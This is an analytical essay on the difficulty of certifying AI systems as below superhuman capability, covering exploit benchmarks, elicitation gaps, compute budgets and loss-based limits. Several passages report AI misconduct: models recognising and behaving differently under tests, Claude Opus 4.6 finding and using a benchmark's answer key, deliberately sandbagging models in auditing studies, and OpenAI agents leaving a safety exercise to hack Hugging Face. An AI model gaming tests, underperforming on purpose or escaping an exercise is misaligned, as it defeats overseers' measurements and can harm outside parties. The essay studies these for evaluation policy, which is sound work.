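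Anthropic already tested for exploit-building, so its staff noticed the ability before general release and restricted access to the model. But they noticed it only after training and had no good way to measure it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough. Academics produced two harder ones within weeks. On one of them, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine using 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did this even once with the same supporting software.

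A user discovered the second ability. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that she gave 125 words of an unpublished column to the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote them, and it named her. It also named her when given a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, while ChatGPT and Gemini mostly named other people. Piper got the same answer on a friend's computer, so account information probably didn't reveal her name.

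One reader suggested a more mundane explanation, that Piper had already tried this with earlier models and "Kelsey Piper" may have become a good guess whenever anyone asks a model to identify an author. However, Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another journalist, Tom Chivers, got the same result with a passage from his own 2019 book, though the model could have seen it in training. Opus 4.7 could not name people who had published little under their own names.

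Few people could name an author from 125 unpublished words, so a model already on sale was probably superhuman at this narrow task. Anthropic may or may not have known, but the public found out because a journalist happened to try it.

### What a clean result takes for granted

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what must be true before a model's failure on a test can show that it lacks a dangerous ability. For a model that already exists, they give three assumptions. These are that the testers have considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks also can't do the harmful tasks they stand in for, and that the testers have brought out everything the model can do.

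The first assumption looks weak after 2026. When the OpenAI agents left a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, they did something the exercise was presumably not designed to test. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and spots a biological threat that no human has noticed. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might keep up with the ideas of human criminals, but not with those of an AI system acting on its own.

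The second assumption held up better, at least for exploits. Opus 4.6 almost never built one in Anthropic's tests, and harder benchmarks later produced similar results. It never took full control on ExploitBench, and it solved only 15 of 898 tasks in the intended way on ExploitGym. Stand-ins worked less well for long sessions on a network. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that earlier testing missed that model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use by Anthropic's staff. The third assumption also often fails, because better tools or instructions can greatly improve a model's results.

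A ban on development also needs forecasts, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these. Three are the ones above, applied to future threats and to the precursor abilities that should give a warning. The other four also look uneven against recent events:

- The dangerous ability can't appear without its precursors. In the Mythos Preview case the precursors did come first: earlier models could find flaws in software, and Opus 4.6 had built two exploits. That is one case, and nobody has a method for showing that the order always holds.
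- The gap between the warning and the full ability is long enough to catch the warning and act on it. Here it was about two months, or one model. That was enough time to restrict the release, but a regulator would have needed to act before the model was trained.
- Testers keep track of everything that makes models better. Barnett and Thiergart consider this feasible if companies report honestly. Outsiders can't do it now. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, had to rely mainly on release dates when comparing leading models, because most developers don't publish how large their models are.
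- Forecasts are accurate. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money Claude models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The amount doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months for models since. A six-month forecast at the old rate would have been nearly nine times too low.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. A regulator could attach a list of these assumptions to each certificate. If several certificates had assumed that exploit-building would take years to mature, officials would have known in April 2026 which ones to reopen. But the list would not help with a threat that nobody had thought of.

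### Estimating the share of unseen tasks

Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar problem when breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and their solution gives a rough estimate of what a sample has missed. Suppose a tester draws 500 tasks at random from everything people ask a system to do, sorts them into kinds, and finds 40 kinds that appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next task is of an unseen kind is about

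40 / 500 = 8%

This is because any of the 500 tasks could equally have arrived last. The last task would have been of a new kind only if no other task in the sample was of that kind, which is true of 40 of the 500. It therefore had an 8% chance of being new, and the next task has nearly the same chance. If another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, sampling error would give this estimate a 95% interval of about 5% to 11%.

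The 8% is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of request are missing or how dangerous they are. If one request in a million is for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 500 has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one.

The rule also fails when designers choose the tasks. A benchmark with 50 kinds of task and ten examples of each has no kind that appears once, so the estimate is 0%, however many kinds the designers forgot. With one example each of 500 kinds, the estimate would be 100%. Both figures reflect only the layout of the benchmark, not what people will ask for. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a "kind", because splitting mathematics into narrow topics produces more kinds that appear once.

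Sampling from actual use avoids the first problem, but a new system has no users yet. Requests to an older model reflect what people thought that model could do, and they leave out anything a system might do without being asked. A regulator could allow a limited release and sample from that, although this is awkward when it is still undecided whether the system may lawfully be released at all.

The method works well when a tester can repeat the same question many times. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models to name mathematical theorems, with 30,000 queries per model and 20 answers per query. They checked the answers against reference works, counted how often each theorem appeared, and used the counts to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older ChatGPT-3.5 (702 compared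 with 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 compared with 1,064).

Extrapolating that far is risky. The plain formula for the number of new theorems multiplies the number seen once by 100, subtracts 10,000 times the number seen twice, adds a million times the number seen three times, and so on. A single miscounted theorem could change the result by a million, so Li and colleagues use a version that shrinks the later terms. They conclude that models' answers typically show 20–50% of their knowledge, though 21 of the 36 results for theorems and diseases are above 50%. Asking for theorems also can't show that a model is good at recognising authors.

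Regulators can estimate how many dangerous abilities their lists of things to test leave out, using a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose two teams work separately. One lists 30 dangerous abilities, the other lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team thought of 60% of the first team's abilities. If it thought of 60% of all the abilities that matter, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. Teams that have read the same papers will overlap more than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't count abilities that neither team could have imagined.

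### How gaps in testing delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A detection rate *r*(*u*) describes how thoroughly the tests cover level *u*, and is zero where there are no tests. If the law sets a threshold at *y*\* and the best system has reached a higher level *y*, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

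exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

With a constant rate of 0.5 and a system two levels above the threshold, that chance is e^(−1), or 37%. Bova and colleagues compare thorough tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their published results:

| Threshold and coverage | Chance of still missing the crossing at level 10, thorough tests | The same, sparse tests |
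|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, even coverage | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Threshold at 5, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Threshold at 8, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, thorough testing of less dangerous systems makes no difference, because nearly all of it is below the threshold.

If systems rise by one level per step and test coverage is even, thorough tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and sparse tests after 1.5. A regulator would go on certifying prohibited systems during that delay. When coverage thins out above level 6, the average delay with sparse tests falls to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only crossings that the tests eventually detect. An official who tracked the average delay would think that testing had improved, even though the chance of missing the crossing altogether had risen from 8% to 41%.

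The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to work out real detection rates from published evaluations. The model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. Even so, their advice seems sound. They recommend that testers with a limited budget divide it between tests near the current level of ability and harder ones, and start early. Tests well above the threshold give a regulator a second chance to notice a system that earlier tests wrongly cleared. If an ability has no tests at any level, the chance of missing it stays at 100% however capable systems become.

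### AI models that search for abilities

Evaluators can widen coverage by having an AI model invent the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model as a "scientist" and another as the subject. In each round, the scientist sees some of the tasks found so far and writes a new type of task as a computer program, with instructions and a scoring rule. If the new task is too similar to existing ones, the scientist discards it. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and a program or an AI judge scores the answers.

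With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. Some results were surprising for 2024: GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to apply three simple changes to a sentence. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The AI judge's scores agreed well with the reviewers' overall (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but less well on very difficult tasks, and the judge was slightly too generous. The weaker agreement on difficult tasks is a serious limitation for certification, because superhuman ability would appear on those tasks.

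After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was far from complete. Repeating the search with GPT-4o produced similar collections of tasks. Using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist instead produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many of these tasks were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. A regulator would therefore gain more from using several different scientists than from running a longer search with one. All the tasks were short text tasks, far simpler than breaking into a browser. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as an addition to existing tests. Newer models would make much better scientists, but they could still share blind spots with the systems they examine.

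### Whether a general weakness would show everywhere

If AI abilities rise and fall together, a system that does poorly on the tested abilities will probably do poorly on the rest, so a regulator wouldn't need a complete list of abilities.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular setting) on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79. A single general score accounted for 79% of the variation in results. Mythos Preview fits the pattern, since Anthropic reported large gains on many benchmarks besides those for hacking.

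Even with a correlation of 0.79 between two abilities, a system that is average on the tested one has about a 5% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average on the untested one, assuming scores follow a bell curve. That would put it ahead of 84% of models. With 20 such untested abilities, the chance that at least one is that high is 64% if the prediction errors are independent. Predicting from several tested abilities would reduce this risk.

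Part of the correlation also comes from comparing models released years apart, which, as Epoch AI notes, differ on almost any task. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share of the largest factor in a three-factor analysis fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Three factors also predicted results on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one, though one factor did better under a different family of statistical methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds that the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once models trained to reason step by step arrived. The later figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

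These studies also cover only abilities that someone has tested. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and treats this partly as a defect, because it suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. High correlations among ten similar tests give little reason to expect that an ability unlike any of them would correlate as strongly.

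Individual models can also be much better at some tasks than at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a smaller second component reflecting strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and mathematics, though it is only borderline significant. The gaps on particular tasks are much clearer. GPT-6 Astra excels at mathematics but completes half as many Remote Labor Index projects as Claude Fable 5.2, and Opus 4.7 recognised Piper's column when its main rivals could not.

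Even a perfect correlation would not be enough for a certificate, because these studies rank AI models against each other, while the law compares them with people. Suppose every model that is better at chemistry is also better at recognising authors. The weakest model could still be far worse than chemists at chemistry and far better than any human at recognising authors.

Correlation is more useful for comparing an applicant with systems that already have certificates. If a small model trails a certified system by a wide margin on every test, it is unlikely to be far ahead on an untested ability, and the regulator could reasonably give it a shorter examination. But the most capable systems, which most need a thorough examination, have no stronger certified system to compare them with.

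## Untapped ability and gains after the test

Even when testers examine the right ability, they measure only what they manage to get out of the system. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing time and further training they use to do this. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what the system did in the test and what it could have done that day. If the gap is large enough, the certificate is already false when the regulator issues it. A true certificate can also become false later, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same model. Ability added after the test is a *post-test gain*.

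### Why a test can understate a system

On CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart recount that a project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator who had set the limit at 50% and relied on the first result would have wrongly certified the model as below that limit.

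Refusals can also hide ability. A model trained to turn down dangerous requests may decline to write an exploit that it could write, so testers need a version without that training. Token limits can hide ability too, because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails it, even if it could have finished with more.

Testers sometimes set the token allowance low on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task on its suite of short hacking tasks. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. The cap makes it possible to compare models, but the resulting scores don't establish an upper limit on what any of them can do.

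### Systems that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed records of both to 12 models and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

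This shows what models can do when asked, and they may not think to do it otherwise. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked inside a model and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also concludes that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

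A system that recognises a test may score higher or lower than it otherwise would. In one incident that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key and used it. A score inflated this way could lead to a false refusal, in which a system below the superhuman line is denied a certificate. A system that does worse when it recognises a test could get a false certificate. Suppose a system must score below 50% to be certified, and it scores 40%. If recognising the test lowered its score by 15 points, it would perform at 55% in ordinary use. More trials of the same test would measure the 40% more precisely but would not reveal the 15-point drop.

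Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score, however many runs go into it, can't reveal whether a system performs differently under test-like and realistic conditions. Testers have to compare results under both, which is impossible for tasks that exist only as tests, such as many competition problems.

### Training the system on the task

Testers try to close the elicitation gap by using several prompts, better software and larger budgets. They can also *fine-tune* the system, which means training it further on examples of the task.

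In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team altered some models so that they underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could train them. But training on a single correct example of the task always restored an altered model's full performance. Better prompts did not do so reliably, and training on other tasks did not do so at all.

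To certify a system, a regulator only needs to know how good it is after training, so the second team's poor record at spotting underperformance matters less than it seems. Training also raised the scores of some unaltered models, which made the altered ones harder to identify but brought out more of what the models could do.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports similar success with another technique, which recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven altered models. In both projects, however, the researchers had created the underperformance themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than a system that came to underperform on its own. Their tests also covered only tasks with clear right answers.

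Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can train a system on examples of abilities that humans lack. This is a serious problem for measuring the full extent of a superhuman system's abilities. It is less serious for a certificate that a system is below human level, because people can supply examples up to that level. Supplying them is still difficult in fields such as company strategy, where experts can't agree on what a correct example is.

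A developer might also complain that the tester's training had created the ability instead of revealing it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that common training methods can do either, depending on how people use them. The complaint has some force if a law bans only systems that already have an ability, but little if the law also covers systems that someone could easily modify to gain it.

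### More computing time

Computing time is the best-measured source of post-test gains. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared published charts for several reasoning models in 2025. He found that a hundredfold increase in the computing a model uses to answer often lifts its score from about 20% to 80%. This improves the odds of success 16-fold, from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour. The same improvement in odds would lift a score of 5% to 46%. Some models level off well before that.

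McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of the range that published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
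| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

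AI models can solve more hacking tasks when they are given a larger token budget. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On simulated multi-step attacks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Achieving these gains required no special skill from the person running the model.

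Some results suggest smaller gains from extra computation. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, neither a higher effort setting nor combining three runs improved GPT-5.6 Terra's score. But the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, so this is little evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports diminishing returns in two open models. One gained 8.7 points when its token budget doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, and a further 7.3 points when it doubled again to 8,000. Its gain per token fell by more than half, but its gain per doubling fell only slightly.

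To see whether a larger budget would still help, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply the score is rising at the largest budget they tried:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if the slope is below 1, which means that the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts at each, that is at most one extra success. All ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their limit.

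A flat curve is better evidence, but it shows only that more tokens no longer help with the supporting software used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up throughout and describe their results as a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that extra computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

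### A system that reaches the line at eight times the budget

AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose a law sets the line for hacking at 8 hours, so that a system reaches it by completing 80% of the tasks that take an expert a working day. A tester who uses the smaller budget would measure about 2 hours and certify one of these models as below the line, even though it would exceed the line with the larger budget.

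A simple curve through AISI's two estimates gives the horizon at other budgets:

horizon in hours = 2 × (budget / 2.5 million)^0.65

| Budget per task, in tokens | 80% time horizon | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | below the line |
| 10 million | 4.9 hours | below |
| 21 million | 8 hours | at the line |
| 50 million | 14 hours | above |

The system therefore reaches the line at a little over eight times the tested budget. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, 21 million tokens cost about $1,050, which many customers could afford.

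Testing at 50 million tokens would have prevented this mistake, but could lead to the same mistake at a higher threshold. If the curve continued, the horizon would be 22 hours at 100 million tokens, so a test at 50 million would miss a system that could reach a 20-hour threshold.

The cost also rises with task length. AISI finds that agents need millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. At $50 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt costs up to $50,000, so the 299 failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $15 million.

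### Better software, new tools and further training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared improvements by estimating how much more training computation would have had the same effect. If a model with a new tool performs as well as one trained with five times the computation, the tool is worth a factor of five. Most of the methods in the paper were worth a factor of more than five on at least one benchmark, and some were worth more than 20. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 at factual questions and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training computation. Teaching a model to use such methods typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

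The models in that study are long outdated, but newer ones still benefit from added software. ProofCouncil's software helped GPT-6 Astra on First Proof, and similar software took the small Nemotron model past the gold threshold in olympiad programming.

Testers can't evaluate a model with supporting software that doesn't exist yet, and AI models increasingly write such software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models wrote supporting software for GPT-5.4-mini. The small model's own software helped somewhat, but software from stronger models helped much more. Customers could therefore use a newly released, stronger model to improve an older, certified one.

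Testers also lack access to some tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "asset gain" for improvements that come from combining a model with things its developer doesn't have, such as classified weapons data or undisclosed software flaws. A government with such data could get more from a certified model than a civilian tester could, and might not tell anyone.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what software and computing can add. Many of the most impressive results started from a leading model. This is a good reason to worry less about weak systems, but it makes strong ones harder to certify. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. A test with a fixed computing budget is therefore likely to underestimate the systems closest to superhuman level by the most.

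### Ten thousand agents

On 5 September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow, under a smooth outside force, can produce unlimited speeds within a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all the agents had worked the whole time, that would be about a century of agent time.

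The roughly 10,000 agents used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million each. AISI already gives a single agent up to 50 million tokens for one hacking task, though that figure includes text the agent reads. Testing one agent on an ordinary budget would have covered roughly one ten-thousandth of this system.

Testing the whole group would be very expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Astra's public price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, and 299 failed runs of that size would cost $1.9 billion. Smaller groups can also do a lot. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

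It isn't obvious what a regulator should have tested. The agents ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. OpenAI's staff gave them the Euler solution, moved agents over from other problems and used the company's Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups. A certificate for the model alone might have been accurate for a single agent but not for the group.

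The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't specify whether 10,000 cooperating copies of a model count as one "artificial intelligence system." If they count separately, a developer could keep a superhuman system legal by dividing it into agents that are each below superhuman level. Otherwise, the regulator has to decide how many copies to test.

It would be better to certify a model together with a budget. A certificate could state that a model stays below superhuman level even with the best available software and up to $10 million of computing per task. Goemans and colleagues recommend a similar standard, based on what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. The regulator would still have to decide whose resources to assume. A budget based on what a small business could spend would be too low for a large company, and few testers can match what a government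 could spend.

### Released weights and "easily modified" systems

Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on a suitable computer. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit computing time, refuse requests and withdraw the model if somebody finds a dangerous new use for it. If the company publishes the weights, other people can keep copies that no official can recall.

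Those copies can benefit from later improvements in software, tools and training methods, and from falling computing prices. Goemans and colleagues report that a new way of combining attempts let Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are also public, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, so a certificate for a private model also depends on the company's security.

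The bill covers any system that someone "can easily" modify to reach human level. To show that a system is outside this definition, an evaluator would need to try at least the following:

- running it with the best public agent software, and with new software written by the strongest available model
- connecting it to tools it lacks, such as a browser or a specialist database
- raising its computing budget until its scores stop rising
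- running teams of copies
- fine-tuning it on human examples in each domain, including training that removes its refusals

An evaluator who can make or leave out each of five changes has 32 combinations to test, or 640 across 20 domains. The evaluator can't safely test only the combination that includes every change, because changes can interfere with each other. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt that used the same total budget.

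Someone also has to decide how much spending still counts as "easily". If it means less than 1% of the training cost, the limit is $500,000 for a model that cost $50 million, the estimate for GPT-4 that Davidson and colleagues cite. For a model that cost $1 billion, the limit is $10 million, which few people would call easy. A fixed limit would be more sensible, but the same sum buys more computing every year.

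### Certifying a stated configuration

A developer could reply that a certificate could cover only a stated configuration, such as one copy of the model, running on the company's own servers and software, and using at most 10 million tokens per task. In the hacking example, that certificate would be true, because the time horizon at 10 million tokens is 4.9 hours, below the 8-hour line.

The company could enforce some of these limits quite well. It would notice a customer who tried to run 10,000 agents, since the bill would reach millions of dollars. It would find it much harder to notice someone spending $1,050 on a task instead of $500. Limiting each session would not limit each task, because a customer could divide a long task into several sessions and copy notes from one to the next. McFadyen and colleagues' software does something similar within a single run, replacing earlier parts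 of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. Customers can also open several accounts.

Cloud companies could help by checking customers' identities and looking for unusual computing patterns. Goemans and colleagues discuss both measures, but acknowledge that privacy law is an obstacle and that misuse may not stand out from ordinary heavy use.

The limits also have to apply to the company's own staff. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that customers couldn't use, and the Sanders–Casar bill covers development as well as release. A certificate for the configuration that customers get doesn't show that the systems the company uses internally are below superhuman level.

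The wording of the law creates another difficulty. Raising a token limit takes seconds, so if it counts as a modification, it is surely an easy one. A certificate for one configuration then wouldn't show that the system is lawful. Legislators could make it an offence to run a certified model outside its stated configuration. That would work reasonably well for models that stay on a company's servers, provided the company links each customer's sessions and keeps records that inspectors can check. It wouldn't work for published weights, because anyone with a copy can change the settings in private.

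Systems that keep learning while in use would need another rule. Goemans and colleagues note that most current models don't do this, but if their successors do, even a company that changes no settings will soon be running a different system from the one the regulator tested.

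## Inferring capability from training loss, compute and composite scores

Direct tests can fail because systems already score near the maximum, a grader can't judge the answers, or nobody thought to test an ability. A regulator might avoid these problems by using an indirect measure, such as how much computing a company used to train a system. But an indirect measure can support a certificate only if it sets an upper limit on ability. Even if more capable systems usually have higher values, the applicant's system might be an exception.

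### How the three measures work

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Here "parameters" is the number of weights in the model, and "tokens" is the length of the text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work. An inspector who doesn't know the model's size can estimate the total from the chips instead. Ten thousand chips that can each do up to 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10^25 operations.

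*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model some text and notes the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

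A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%. Researchers also call the loss *log-perplexity*, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of it.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It uses a version of the item response formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

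Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates all three from the scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a rise in *C* from 140 to 150 lifts a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

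### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers' other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. On this view, loss tracks the source of new abilities, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

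Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what these capabilities will be and acknowledges that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking their behaviour to become less effective. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each one until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

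OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster than before. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.88 to 0.70 would take about eight years at the old rate and 14 months at the new one.

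The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power it already had. The data are also limited to loss on a small set of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

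### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious drawback for certification is that loss doesn't include the effect of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Much of a model's skill at science problems and programming comes from that stage.

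oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's comparisons. They use Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks, so the last column adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | – | 133 | 134 |
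| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is an informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet.) The two indexes aren't directly comparable, but they rank the models in the same order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, yet o3 scores about ten points higher on capability. If a regulator had required a loss above 0.89, o3 would have passed and the less capable GPT-4.5 would have failed.

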